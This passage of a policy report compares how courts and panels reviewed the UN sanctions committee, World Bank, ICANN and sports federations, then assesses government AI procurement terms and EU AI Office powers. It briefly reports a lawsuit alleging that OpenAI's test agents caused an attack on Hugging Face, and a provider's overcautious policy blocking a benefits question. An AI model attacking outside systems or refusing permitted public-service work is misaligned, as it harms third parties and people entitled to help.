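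A panel reviewing an AI provider's decisions would also need a rule for when the provider withholds evidence. Facebook left some of the Oversight Board's questions unanswered with little consequence, whereas a platform that sends Appeals Centre Europe nothing loses the case. Appeals Centre Europe's approach would suit a public agency better because the agency cannot see the provider's release tests. If the provider withheld them, the panel would decide on the agency's figures alone.

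## What happened when courts and panels reviewed other bodies with cross-border power?

Judges ruled against a committee of the United Nations Security Council because nobody would show them the committee's evidence, in a case that took more than a decade. The World Bank, ICANN (which manages the internet's domain names) and two sports federations have also had to defend their decisions before outside courts or panels. Some of these reviews changed what the body did, and others changed almost nothing.

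### The UN's list of terrorism suspects

A series of Security Council resolutions, beginning in 1999, required every UN member to freeze the money of people associated with Osama bin Laden, Al-Qaida or the Taliban. A committee of diplomats from the Council's fifteen members kept the list of these people. When a state proposed a name, the committee added it if no member objected, without hearing the person or showing them the evidence.

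The UN put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its sanctions list in October 2001. At first only a government could ask the committee to remove him. But the EU froze his money in Europe by copying the UN list into its own regulation, which he could challenge in the EU's courts.

The EU's lower court largely declined to examine the freeze in 2005, because that would have meant reviewing the Security Council indirectly. In September 2008 the CJEU disagreed, holding that EU judges could test the regulation against fundamental rights because it was an EU act, even though it implemented a Security Council resolution. The court annulled the regulation as it applied to Kadi, who had not been told the evidence against him or given a chance to answer it, and gave the EU three months to fix the problem.

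The European Commission obtained a summary of reasons from the UN committee, sent it to Kadi, took his comments and listed him again. In 2010 the lower court annulled that decision too. Diritti Comparati's *Kadi II, or the happy ending of K’s trial* reports that the judges found the Commission's procedure superficial and formalistic, because Kadi had still seen nothing beyond the summary. The Commission, the Council of the EU and Britain appealed with the support of thirteen governments and lost in July 2013. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court dismisses the appeals against the General Court’s ‘Kadi II’ judgment* (2013), the EU could not restrict him without evidence of his involvement in terrorism.

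In *Kadi II*, the EU's Court of Justice examined the UN's reasons for sanctioning Kadi one at a time and found none of them substantiated. *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (European Sanctions, 2013) explains that the judges did not fault the Commission for withholding evidence, because it had none beyond the UN's summary. A benefits official who signs a model's recommendation without opening the file is in much the same position as the Commission.

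The CJEU could annul only the EU's freeze, and Kadi's name stayed on the UN list. But in December 2009, fifteen months after the first judgment, the Security Council created an Ombudsperson that listed people could apply to directly. The Ombudsperson gathers information from governments, talks to the applicant and reports to the committee. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove someone has taken effect after 60 days unless all fifteen members agree to keep the name or one of them refers the decision to the Council. Kadi came off the list through this process in October 2012, nine months before his last court victory.

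The UN Ombudsperson's 26th report to the Council records 100 cases that ended in a decision by the committee. Applicants succeeded in 70 of them, which removed 65 people and 28 organisations from the list. The committee therefore changed its mind often, but applicants probably have stronger cases than those who don't apply, so this does not mean that 70% of the list was wrong. The Ombudsperson's office serves only the list for Al-Qaida and the Islamic State group, and people on the UN's other sanctions lists have a weaker procedure.

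No court could give the Security Council orders, but the Council gave way because it relied on national banks and governments to carry out its asset freezes, and courts had begun to stop them. In 2009, a Canadian judge compared a listed man's position to that of Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*. The resolution that created the Ombudsperson took note of "challenges, both legal and otherwise", without directly naming the court rulings as the cause.

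### The World Bank and its Inspection Panel

The World Bank lends to governments for projects such as dams and roads, and has policies on how borrowers should treat people living where the projects are built. In the 1980s and early 1990s, the Bank financed a dam on India's Narmada river that was expected to displace a great many villagers. They could not realistically sue the Bank, because it has broad immunity in national courts. In 1993, the Bank's board created the Inspection Panel to hear complaints from people in their position.

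Two or more people can ask the World Bank's Inspection Panel to investigate whether the Bank broke its own policies and harmed them. Under its governing resolution (World Bank, 2020), the Panel has three members of different nationalities, who each serve a single five-year term. By May 2026 it had received 186 complaints about projects in 56 countries, according to The Conversation's *The World Bank wants to change the way it manages complaints* (2026), by two law professors who helped set up the Panel. That is about six a year. The World Bank Group Task Force's *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026), which the Bank's boards commissioned, found the Panel's admission rules more restrictive than those of comparable banks. Borrowers don't have to tell people that the Panel exists, and people living near a project may not know that the Bank is paying for it.

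The Panel's powers are limited. It needs the board's approval to open an investigation, and it has no mandate to recommend a remedy. It reports what it found, and the Bank's management then writes an action plan, which the Panel can check only under certain conditions. By September 2017, it had investigated 34 of the 120 requests it had received.

It has still changed some decisions. In Uganda, road construction exposed women and girls to sexual abuse by workers. After residents complained, the Bank cancelled its funding and later issued guidance on preventing such abuse in other projects. The task force found that numerous investigations had led management to act and that several had changed how the Bank handles environmental and social harm.

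More than two dozen development institutions have set up bodies like the Inspection Panel, by the Panel's own count. Accountability Counsel's *Accountability in action or inaction?* (2025) examined all 2,270 complaints made to sixteen of these bodies up to 2022. Only 15% of closed complaints led to any commitment by the bank or its client, and only 10% led to a commitment that was carried out. Among complaints that the bodies accepted as eligible, the figures were 46% and 31%. These percentages imply that the bodies accepted roughly one closed complaint in three, so most complainants lost before anyone examined the harm. Accountability Counsel helps communities bring such complaints, so its researchers may judge the banks harshly, but they counted any commitment, however small.

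### Jam v. IFC and the Cambodian loans

The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that lends to private companies, helped to finance a coal-fired power station at Mundra, in the Indian state of Gujarat, on condition that the owner met environmental standards. The IFC's watchdog, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman, found that the IFC had not complied with its own policies. Two law professors say that the IFC ignored the finding.

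Local residents, a local government body and a fishworkers' rights group then sued the IFC in Washington (Midpage, *Budha Jam v. International Finance*, 2021). A 1945 American statute gives international organisations the same immunity "as is enjoyed by foreign governments". The IFC argued that this meant the almost complete immunity that foreign governments had in 1945 (American Journal of International Law, *Jam v. International Finance Corp*, 2019). In February 2019 the Supreme Court held by seven votes to one that international organisations have only the immunity that foreign governments have now (Kim, *The Supreme Court Rules in Jam v. International Finance Corporation*, 2019). The IFC could therefore be sued over commercial activity in the United States, as foreign governments can.

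The residents still lost. Jones Day's *D.C. Circuit Holds International Finance Corporation Immune From Suit in Lender Liability Action* (2021) explains that the appeal court found the core of their complaint was the plant's operation in India, not the IFC's decisions in Washington. The IFC therefore kept its immunity, and no court decided whether it had been negligent.

The CAO has no court to enforce its findings and depends on the IFC's board, which overruled it in June 2026. The CAO had investigated a complaint about six Cambodian lenders that the IFC had invested in, and concluded that the IFC had broken its sustainability policy and that borrowers had suffered harm. According to ICIJ (2026), a network of investigative journalists, IFC management replied that the policies in question did not apply to microfinance. The board agreed that there had been no breach. According to IFC (2026),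 the board still approved a plan to help the eighteen complainants, including by restructuring their loans, and to support a financial ombudsman for Cambodia.

The eighteen may therefore get something. But two advocates for affected communities write in TriplePundit's *At the World Bank, “Efficiency” is Code for “Weak Accountability”* (2026) that the board also stopped the CAO from taking up other microfinance complaints, and that its head resigned. This changes the rule for the worse for others in the same position.

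The World Bank created the Panel in 1993 after years of protest over Narmada, and the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026) calls it a concession that the affected communities extracted. Members of the US Congress, led by Barney Frank, also made it clear that American contributions to the Bank's fund for the poorest countries depended on reform. The Bank has more freedom now because it can redesign an existing panel. In June 2026 its boards decided to merge the Panel, a separate dispute resolution service and the CAO under a single head. The World Bank (2026) promises that the new body will report to the boards, not to management, and will not weaken existing protections, but its rules had not been written when the boards approved it.

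Immunity gives these institutions a reason to offer review, because an internal remedy helps them argue that they don't need to face a court. After the Cambodian decision, campaigners' joint statement, published by Both ENDS (2026), argued that the CAO can no longer credibly shield the IFC from liability. An AI provider has no such immunity, so it is easier to sue than the IFC but has less to gain from offering a panel in place of a court.

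### ICANN and the internet's names

ICANN, a non-profit corporation in California, decides which internet address endings, such as .com, exist and which organisation runs each one. Its power comes from contracts and its control over the master list that computers use to find names, not from any statute. This makes it the most like a model provider of these bodies.

ICANN lets outsiders take part in its rulemaking far more than an AI provider does. It publishes draft policies for comment, many of them written by companies, user groups and technical experts in open working groups, and governments sit on an advisory committee. In 2012 ICANN invited applications for new domain endings, and in two cases governments on this committee objected to an application without giving reasons the applicant could answer.

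DotConnectAfrica, a non-profit organisation based in Nairobi, applied to run .africa, but the African Union backed a rival. In June 2013, ICANN's board accepted an objection from governments and stopped DotConnectAfrica's application. Brazil and Peru objected to Amazon's application for .amazon because the name also belongs to a region and its people, and ICANN refused the application in 2014.

Both applicants used ICANN's Independent Review Process, which lets anyone materially harmed by a board decision ask a panel of arbitrators whether the board broke ICANN's articles of incorporation or bylaws. ICANN maintained that the panels could only give advice, but the DotConnectAfrica panel declared its rulings binding. The panel had also ordered ICANN to stop work on the rival's application until the case was over.

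In July 2015 that panel ruled for DotConnectAfrica because ICANN's board had followed the governments' objection without asking for reasons or investigating. ICANN resumed the evaluation, but DotConnectAfrica failed it because it lacked the required support from African governments, and the rival began to run .africa in 2017. DotConnectAfrica's lawsuit also failed, partly because it had told the panel that it could not sue.

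Amazon got more from its review. In July 2017 a majority of the panel held that ICANN's board could not simply defer to the governments and had to judge for itself whether there was a good public-policy reason to refuse Amazon's application. ICANN asked Amazon and the eight countries of the Amazon basin to negotiate, and when they failed to agree, it approved the application in 2019. The review made ICANN give reasons and led it to change its decision, as a review should. It also helped one of the world's richest companies prevail over eight states that had no case of their own before the panel. A review process for AI providers could just as easily help a large software company challenge a rule written to protect claimants.

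ICANN accepted stronger review because it wanted the United States to give up its role in overseeing the master list, which ICANN managed under a contract with the US Commerce Department. In March 2014 the department announced that it would give up this role if ICANN's participants could agree on a replacement that no government controlled. The participants demanded more accountability from ICANN before the change. Bylaws that took effect when the contract ended, on 1 October 2016, make panel rulings binding and enforceable in court, and require ICANN to pay the arbitrators. They also let five groups of participants, one of which represents governments, act together to reject a budget or remove directors.

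The bylaws also provided for a standing panel of arbitrators, but five years later the parties were still choosing arbitrators case by case. By then the American contract had ended, and nobody else had comparable leverage over ICANN.

### Sports federations and their arbitrators

World Athletics, which governs track and field, adopted rules in 2018 for some women with differences of sex development, inborn conditions in which sex characteristics don't all follow the typical female or male pattern. To run international races between 400 metres and a mile, they had to keep their testosterone below a set level for six months, which for many meant taking drugs. Caster Semenya, a South African who had twice won the Olympic 800 metres, refused to comply.

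An athlete can't choose where to challenge a rule like this, because federations require competitors to accept the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), a private tribunal in Lausanne that can annul a federation's rule or penalty. In 2019, two of the three CAS arbitrators found the rules discriminatory but justified as a way to protect fair competition among women. Semenya then appealed to Switzerland's highest court, which briefly suspended the rules for her, lifted the suspension in July 2019 and dismissed her case in 2020. Under Swiss law, that court can set aside an international arbitration award only on a few narrow grounds.

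She then took Switzerland to the European Court of Human Rights. On 10 July 2025 its Grand Chamber, the highest formation, held by fifteen votes to two that Switzerland had denied her a fair hearing. It reasoned that the Swiss judges should have examined her case with particular rigour because the federation had imposed CAS on her as her only option. It did not rule on her discrimination complaint, which it held was outside Switzerland's jurisdiction. She received €80,000 for costs.

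The ruling did not change the rules that kept her out. World Athletics had extended them to every event and halved the permitted testosterone level in 2023, and in September 2025 it began requiring a genetic test for the women's category. Her lawyer said that autumn that Semenya would not reopen the case in Switzerland.

Three weeks after the Semenya ruling, the CJEU went further in a football case. RFC Seraing, a Belgian club, had sold an investment company a share in its players' future transfer value, which FIFA, football's world governing body, forbids. In 2015 FIFA fined the club and temporarily barred it from registering new players. CAS and the Swiss court largely upheld the penalty, and a Belgian appeal court then treated the CAS award as final.

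The CJEU held on 1 August 2025 that courts in the EU may not treat a sports arbitration award as final unless a court has first checked it against EU law. Where a federation imposes arbitration on people whose sport is an economic activity in the EU, a national court must be able to examine in depth whether the award respects basic EU rules, including those on competition and free movement. The court must also be able to grant temporary relief and to refuse the award any effect. The judgment left Belgian judges to decide whether FIFA's penalty against a Belgian club was lawful, ten years after FIFA imposed it.

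Sports bodies have accepted outside review because their decisions have little effect if national courts won't recognise them. In 1993 Switzerland's supreme court accepted an award by the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) against Elmar Gundel, a German rider. But it warned that CAS had close ties to the International Olympic Committee, which paid for it and could change its statutes. The next year the sports organisations moved CAS under a separate council.

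| Body | Who could complain | What the reviewer could order | What changed | What forced the body to accept review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN sanctions committee | The person on the list | Courts: an end to the EU's freeze. Ombudsperson: removal, unless all fifteen members object or the Council decides | 70 of 100 applications succeeded | Courts in states that had to carry out the freeze |
| World Bank and IFC | People whom a project harms | Nothing; the board decides | Some remedies and new policies; in 2026 the board overruled the IFC's watchdog | Protest, and US control over funds |
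| ICANN | Anyone a board decision materially harms | A temporary halt, and a binding ruling on the bylaws | Amazon got its name; DotConnectAfrica got a proper evaluation | A US government contract |
| World Athletics and FIFA | Athletes and clubs | CAS: an end to the rule or penalty. Courts: no effect for the CAS award | European courts must examine awards more closely; athletics rules became stricter | Courts that decide whether to recognise awards |

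### When review worked, and whether a provider fits

Review changed a body's decisions when an outsider controlled something the body needed. EU judges mattered to the Security Council because its sanctions would have been nearly useless if they didn't apply in Europe. ICANN could not become independent until the US Commerce Department gave up its oversight role. By contrast, the IFC's board could reject the Cambodian findings because no court or donor was ready to make it accept them.

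A court could treat a model provider the way the CJEU treated the Security Council, leaving the company's update in place but forbidding its own country's agency to rely on the update until someone had tested it. The larger the customer, the more the provider would care. In the example of the three benefits assistants, country C sends 80% of the queries, country A 16% and country B 4%. A judgment in country C might get the provider to negotiate, but one in country B almost certainly would not. Even country C would be easier for the provider to lose than Europe was for the Security Council, because the provider could still sell to everyone else.

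The applicants who succeeded also knew what had happened to them and who had done it. Kadi could see his name on a list, and Amazon had a letter of refusal. The villagers who might complain to the Inspection Panel are often in a worse position, and the woman in country B is worse off still, since she doesn't know her answer was wrong. An agency is much better placed to know these things. If a provider suspends an agency's account, the agency is as easy to identify as Kadi was, and if the agency has kept figures on refused questions, it can show a pattern.

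Review bodies can also accept complaints from organisations on behalf of people who don't know enough to complain. Accountability Counsel found that complaints were significantly more likely to lead to commitments, and to their fulfilment, when civil society groups supported them, though this may be partly because such groups choose stronger cases. A welfare charity in country B could run its own tests on the assistant and file a complaint based on the results.

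Every successful reviewer applied a written rule, often the reviewed body's own. AI providers have written rules too, but these barely cover what would matter most to a benefits agency. A panel can learn from a usage policy when the provider may cut off a customer. But neither OpenAI's Model Spec nor Claude's constitution limits how much worse a new version may get at reading eligibility rules before the provider must hold it back. Neither document would therefore give a panel a standard for judging the update that raised wrong answers from 2% to 3%.

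Who decides what the rule means matters just as much. ICANN's arbitrators interpreted the bylaws for themselves, even when the board disagreed. At the IFC, the management that the CAO was investigating disputed the CAO's reading of the policy and persuaded the board that it did not cover microfinance. A provider that could decide what its own policy means could exempt itself in the same way, and it could also rewrite the policy. Since 2016, ICANN's board has needed the consent of ICANN's participants to change the most important bylaws, including those on review.

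The Ombudsperson's procedure suggests a way to strengthen a reviewer who can't give orders. When the committee's members disagree about a recommendation to remove a name, the name usually comes off, so inaction favours the applicant. By contrast, the Inspection Panel's findings have no effect until management and the board act on them. A panel for AI providers could use a procedure like the Ombudsperson's, in which a recommendation to keep an old version available would take effect unless the company's full board voted against it within a few weeks and published its reasons.

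These precedents transfer worst to AI providers on speed. Kadi waited nearly seven years for his first win in court, and Semenya spent seven years in litigation, which might have been the rest of her career at 800 metres. Providers replace models within a year or two, so a ruling that took seven years would concern a version nobody could still run. DotConnectAfrica's panel took under two years, and its most useful order came early, when it stopped ICANN from giving the name away before the panel ruled.

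A suspended agency account meets most of these conditions, because there is a known complainant and a written policy, and restoring access costs the provider little. A harmful update meets them only if agencies pool their results and someone has set a written limit on extra errors before the release. The provider has no reason to set that limit itself, so someone whose money or permission it needs will have to.

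## Can governments write these duties into their contracts?

A benefits agency can set a limit on extra errors before it signs a contract, while the provider still wants the sale. A contract also avoids most of the argument about whether global administrative law is really law, because the provider agrees to the terms and a court can enforce them. It also meets Stewart's strict definition of accountability, since an identified customer can demand an explanation and withhold payment.

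The most useful contract terms for the man with the disability claim would preserve evidence. The provider would keep the version of the model that read his file available until the deadline for appeals had passed, and would help if a judge asked how that version behaved. The agency itself would want test results, the right to run its own tests or send an auditor, and a warning before the model changed. It can make these terms a condition of bidding, before its staff depend on any provider's model.

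### The American, Californian and Chilean agreements

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys for American federal agencies and negotiates discounts under a programme called OneGov. Its agreement with OpenAI halves the price of using ChatGPT until the end of 2028. When GSA announced the deal in September 2026, it said that agencies would pay no platform fee and have no minimum order, and that state, local and tribal governments could buy too. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) puts the eligible workforce at about 23 million people.

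According to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), a blog post based on GSA's list of terms, OpenAI must in return give GSA data on usage and cost savings, and the two sides will assess progress after one year. The data will show how much agencies use ChatGPT, but not how often it gives them wrong answers. The agreement also includes "most-favored pricing", which normally means that the seller may not give comparable customers a better price.

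The agreement may contain more. GSA says it incorporates the agency's AI terms and conditions but does not say which version, and at that point GSA had only proposed its new standard clause. The announced terms provide transparency to the buyer, mostly about money, and some participation through the one-year checkpoint. They do not oblige OpenAI to give reasons for changing a model or to accept independent review.

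California's December 2026 agreement offers the same discount, also with no fee per user and no minimum. The state's attorney general had sued OpenAI only weeks earlier, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California*. The suit alleges that OpenAI's test agents caused a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and that the company misled the public about its testing. California therefore had good reason to ask for test results and incident reports, but the announced terms cover only price and access and include none of the four tools.

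OpenAI's *Expanding AI access for California’s public servants* suggests that the company's deal with California could speed up the processing of government applications. The state has some freedom to leave. Its departments have promised OpenAI no minimum spending, and they can also buy Claude at half price under an agreement described in the California Department of Technology's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026).

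Chile's memorandum of November 2026 is non-binding and commits neither side to invest or buy, as Constantin reports, and the two sides will settle later what each of them provides. A joint team will set goals and a first work plan, which gives Chile's science ministry some participation, but the memorandum doesn't provide for transparency, reason-giving or review. Chile has lost little so far, because it has bought nothing and can still ask for these duties when it negotiates a purchase.

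### Standard clauses for buying AI

GSA's proposed clause of June 2026 goes much further than any of the three agreements. It would apply when a language model processes government data, unless the model is incidental to the purchase or part of a common product such as a word processor. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, explain that a contractor would have to:

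- give 30 days' written notice before adding, replacing or materially changing a model
- give notice within seven days of finding that a change has made the model's answers materially worse, more biased or less safe
- give 30 days' notice before retiring a model, and access to its successor for a minimum evaluation period
- let the government run its own automated tests, without showing the contractor the questions

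Each notice would have to describe the drawbacks of the change, how the contractor evaluated it and how to reverse it. This comes closer to requiring reasons than anything in the three agreements. But the seven-day duty starts only when somebody finds the problem, and a provider that doesn't know a country's benefit rules is unlikely to find a one-point rise in wrong answers about them. The agency's right to run tests would therefore matter more than the contractor's duty to report.

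The clause would be less useful in an appeal, because it requires logs that track processing without recording the data itself. This is meant to stop contractors' staff from reading government files. The man with the disability claim needs the prompt and the summary, so his agency would have to keep its own copies.

The clause would also require a contractor to give GSA 30 days' notice before modifying a model to comply with any foreign law or policy. If Albania required a change to a model that American agencies also used, the US government would learn of it in advance, while Albania has no matching right to learn what Washington requires.

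Industry had already softened the proposal. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) compares it with a March draft and finds that it now protects trade secrets, caps some of the contractor's costs, and requires written notice and time to fix a breach before termination over the clause's neutrality rules. The government must also disclose the basis for its decision. The contractor would therefore get notice, reasons and a chance to respond, as a benefit claimant does under administrative law, but the clause gives claimants nothing comparable. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) presents the text as a way to gather comments before the agency decides its next step.

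A network of EU public buyers, supported by the European Commission, first published model clauses for AI purchases in 2023. The March 2025 edition follows the final text of the AI Act and has a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter version for other systems. Agencies can choose whether to use the clauses. Under the full version, the supplier must document and log the system, support human oversight and accept audits. It must also help the agency explain an individual result to the person concerned, including what change in the input would have produced a different result. The CJEU suggested much the same kind of explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

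The EU has postponed most of its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, but an agency can use these clauses to require the same things by contract now. The clauses leave out price, liability and governing law, so each agency must negotiate those separately. They also bind whoever supplies the finished system. If that is an integrator, the model's provider has no duties to the agency under the clauses unless the integrator gets the provider to accept matching terms.

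| Text | Transparency | Participation | Reason-giving | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US agreement with OpenAI (announced terms) | Usage and savings data | One-year checkpoint | Missing | Missing |
| California's agreement with OpenAI (announced terms) | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Chile's memorandum | Missing | Joint team | Missing | Missing |
| GSA's proposed clause | Notice of changes and breaches | Time to evaluate a new model | Drawbacks of each change | The government's own tests |
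| EU model clauses, full version | Documents and logs | Missing | Help in explaining individual results | Audits |

Even the two standard texts provide no equivalent of an appeal. A test or audit can show that a new version is worse, but neither text creates an independent panel that could order the provider to keep the old one.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A contract can also limit what the government does with a model. Anthropic and the US Department of Defense disagreed over such limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The department reportedly insisted on using Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*.

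Both positions have merit. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide which lawful operations its forces carry out. Anthropic argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance that AI makes possible. Like any ordinary supplier, it also had the right to decide what it sells.

The US government went further than an ordinary customer, which would buy elsewhere if it disliked a supplier's terms. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The department labelled the company a "supply chain risk" using a power that Congress created to protect military systems from sabotage and spying. Because of the label, Anthropic could also lose business with other defence contractors.

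Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the order and the label, finding that the government had probably been punishing the company for criticising it in public. In April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different statute, while it considered Anthropic's challenge. The litigation was still under way in late October, when GSA signed a new agreement giving federal agencies 40% off Claude, as Wilkinson (2026) reported in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. California had made its own deal with the company in June despite the federal label, according to The Next Web's *California gives all state agencies access to Claude at half price* (2026).

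GSA's March draft contained a demand similar to the Pentagon's. It would have given the government a licence to use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". The June proposal limits the licence to the work in the contract. Letson and colleagues point out that it still forbids a model to refuse a task because of the supplier's discretionary policies, although it can't require the supplier to retrain the model.

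That ban would help someone whose question about benefits after domestic violence was blocked by a provider's overcautious policy, because the agency could insist on an answer. It would also stop a provider from objecting if an agency wanted to single out a minority for investigation. A narrower clause could list the kinds of question an agency may unlock and the public service each is for, and leave the provider's other limits in place.

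A host state has more to fear from being cut off by its provider than Washington did. Its contract should therefore specify the permitted uses and require the provider to give notice, reasons and time to switch suppliers before suspending an account.

### Why many agencies take the terms on offer

Agencies have the least bargaining power in the cheapest deals. In GSA's *Buy SI* price list, updated in November 2026, Google's Gemini costs $0.47 for a whole federal agency, xAI's Grok $0.42 and Perplexity's assistant $0.25. An agency that pays 47 cents cannot pressure Google by withholding payment. If its contract limits damages to the fees paid, as commercial software contracts often do, it can't recover much either.

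Such prices don't last, and Wilkinson describes agencies dealing with their dependence on promotional offers as the original deals ran out. The newer deals charge by use, and analysts at the research firm Gartner complain that suppliers are not open about how they count and bill usage, so agencies struggle to predict what they will owe.

California State University is in a stronger position because it pays a substantial amount and can leave. LAist reports that the university will pay OpenAI $13 million a year for three years to cover up to 675,000 users, or about $19 per user each year, and that it can cancel every year with advance notice. A customer that can cancel each year has a regular chance to ask for better terms, provided it has tested an alternative.

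Small states usually get the provider's standard terms. Estonia, which got chatbots adapted for its schools, is an exception. Standard terms can hinder oversight. A customer agreement that OpenAI offers government buyers through the reseller Carahsoft forbids customers to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". Read literally, this prohibits an agency from testing its own assistant's filters by trying to trick it, so the agency should get written permission first.

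Integrators are a further obstacle. The March draft, GSA's *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions*, made the contractor responsible for whether the model's provider followed the clause. The June proposal instead sets separate duties for whoever develops, hosts, integrates or delivers the model, and the main contractor must pass those duties on or get written confirmation that the others comply.

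The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' trade association, argues in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that most contractors only use or integrate models and lack the "technical access or contractual leverage" to compel a provider. It wants GSA to excuse contractors when a provider refuses to cooperate. The argument is self-interested but credible. An agency in a small country that buys through a local contractor probably has even less leverage than the American companies in the association. If GSA granted the exemption without binding the provider directly, a provider could avoid the duties by refusing them.

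GSA received more than 75 comments by the August deadline. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports similar objections from Palantir, which asked GSA to withdraw the proposal. Nvidia raised the opposite problem with open-weight models, whose developers may never deal with the government or see its data. Passing the duties on to these developers could shut open models out of government work, removing one of an agency's best alternatives to a dominant provider. For those models, it makes more sense to put the duties on whoever runs the copy of the model.

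An agency can deal with the integrator problem by contracting directly with the provider. GSA's *OneGov IT* lists clear accountability as one reason for negotiating with software makers as well as resellers. An agency that needs an integrator can reject bids that lack a commitment signed by the provider.

Service users are not parties to any of these contracts, and American courts rarely let members of the public enforce a government's agreement with a company. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled that a Californian county could not sue drug companies for overcharging its clinics, even though the companies' agreements with the federal government capped those prices. The county was one of the intended beneficiaries, but the court left enforcement to the federal government. English law is more generous. A 1999 statute lets an outsider enforce a term if the contract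 expressly allows it, but contracts commonly exclude that right.

### Three remedies for the three benefits agencies

Country B, the lightest user of the three, has little bargaining power. If the three countries bought together, B would get the terms that country C, the heaviest user, could negotiate.

The EU bought Covid vaccines jointly for its 27 member states. When AstraZeneca delivered late, the European Commission sued under the contract, and in June 2021 a Brussels court ordered the company to deliver 50 million doses by late September or pay €10 for each missing dose. A small state acting alone would probably have had less success. But the Commission blacked out large parts of the vaccine contracts, and in 2024 the EU's General Court ruled that it had not given the public enough access to them. Joint buyers of AI should agree before negotiating that they will publish the terms, because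 a provider will ask for secrecy.

Country C needs partners less, but sharing the testing would save it time. Checking 3,800 answers takes 38 working days, or about 13 per country if the three split the work. However, pooled results can hide a problem in one country. If only country B's assistant got worse, with its error rate rising from 2% to 3%, the pooled rate would rise to about 2.3%, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in three. Each country would also have to look at the results for its own answers.

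If C preferred to buy alone, B could ask for a clause that entitles it to any notice period or testing right the provider grants another government. GSA already has a similar promise on price. But the clause would make the provider more reluctant to give C generous terms.

Third-party rights would let the woman in country B enforce her agency's contract herself. The EU's standard clauses for sending personal data abroad set a precedent. They let the people whose data is sent enforce many of the terms directly against the foreign company that receives it. Many companies have signed these clauses, so such rights are commercially acceptable.

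They would not get her compensation for the update. If the error rate rises from 2% to 3% and the old version's mistakes all carry over, the update caused at most one wrong answer in three. A court that asks whether the update more likely than not caused her wrong answer would have to find against her. Her better claim is against the agency, which owes her the benefit. A contract could more usefully give service users rights that don't require them to prove what caused an error, such as a right to hear about known errors, and let a welfare charity demand the test results on their behalf.

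A notice period with access to the old version would do the most good, because it could keep the errors from reaching anyone. GSA's proposed 30 days include about 21 working days, in which one expert can check 2,100 answers. Even if an agency working alone had already checked as many answers from the old version, it would have only about a 55% chance of detecting the rise from 2% to 3%. Three agencies working together could check the full 3,800 with a week to spare.

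The contract also needs a rule for what happens next, such as letting agencies stay on the old version if the new one's error rate is at least half a percentage point higher. If agencies checked 1,338 answers from each version, chance would trigger this rule about 18% of the time even when the model had not changed, and a provider would be right to reject it. With 3,800 answers from each version, that would fall to about 6%, and the rule would catch the real rise about 92% of the time.

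All three agencies would then keep the old version while the provider repaired the new one, so their users would avoid the extra wrong answers. The provider could fairly charge for keeping the old version running and end it after perhaps six months, which should be long enough for the provider to repair the fault or for the agencies to move to another supplier.

Before they sign, the agencies can only ask for these terms. If every suitable provider refuses, the agencies will need help from a public authority that can impose duties on providers without their consent.

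## Which public authorities can act on a provider based in another country?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had enforcement powers over foundation models, which allow it to impose duties on providers. Through its AI Office, it can act against a company in California because the AI Act covers any provider that puts a model on the EU market.

### What the Commission can do

Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Commission's powers escalate. The AI Office can demand documents and information. If these are not enough, or if the Act's panel of independent scientists raises an alert, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the provider to fix the problem and, at the extreme, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider can also offer commitments,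 which the Commission can make binding. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would exceed €9 billion.

The rules for evaluations go much further than anything an agency could get by contract. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators can ask for every level of access the provider's own employees have, including access to the trained parameters. They can also make the provider turn off logging that would let it watch their tests. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before formally opening proceedings if it finds, on an initial assessment, that the provider has broken the Act.

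Providers have the protections of ordinary administrative law. Before the Commission fines a provider, it sends the provider its preliminary findings, allows at least 21 days for a reply, and gives access to the file.

Agencies have a smaller role. The Act lets a "downstream provider", an organisation that builds a model into its own AI system, complain to the AI Office. If the Commission opens proceedings because of the complaint and then wants to drop them, it must first hear the complainant. A German benefits agency that launched an assistant under its own name could complain about OpenAI, but Estonian schools could not, because they use ChatGPT itself.

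The agency would still need to identify a breach, and no rule in the Act requires a new version of a model to interpret eligibility rules as well as the old one did. The agency could argue that the provider had not told it enough about the model's limitations, and the Commission could then order the provider to improve its documentation. To get the old version back, the agency would probably have to show a systemic risk, the Act's term for harm that can spread widely across the EU. One agency's extra errors would hardly qualify. The same errors in many countries' benefits assistants might, but someone would have to compile them across those countries.

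### The first cases

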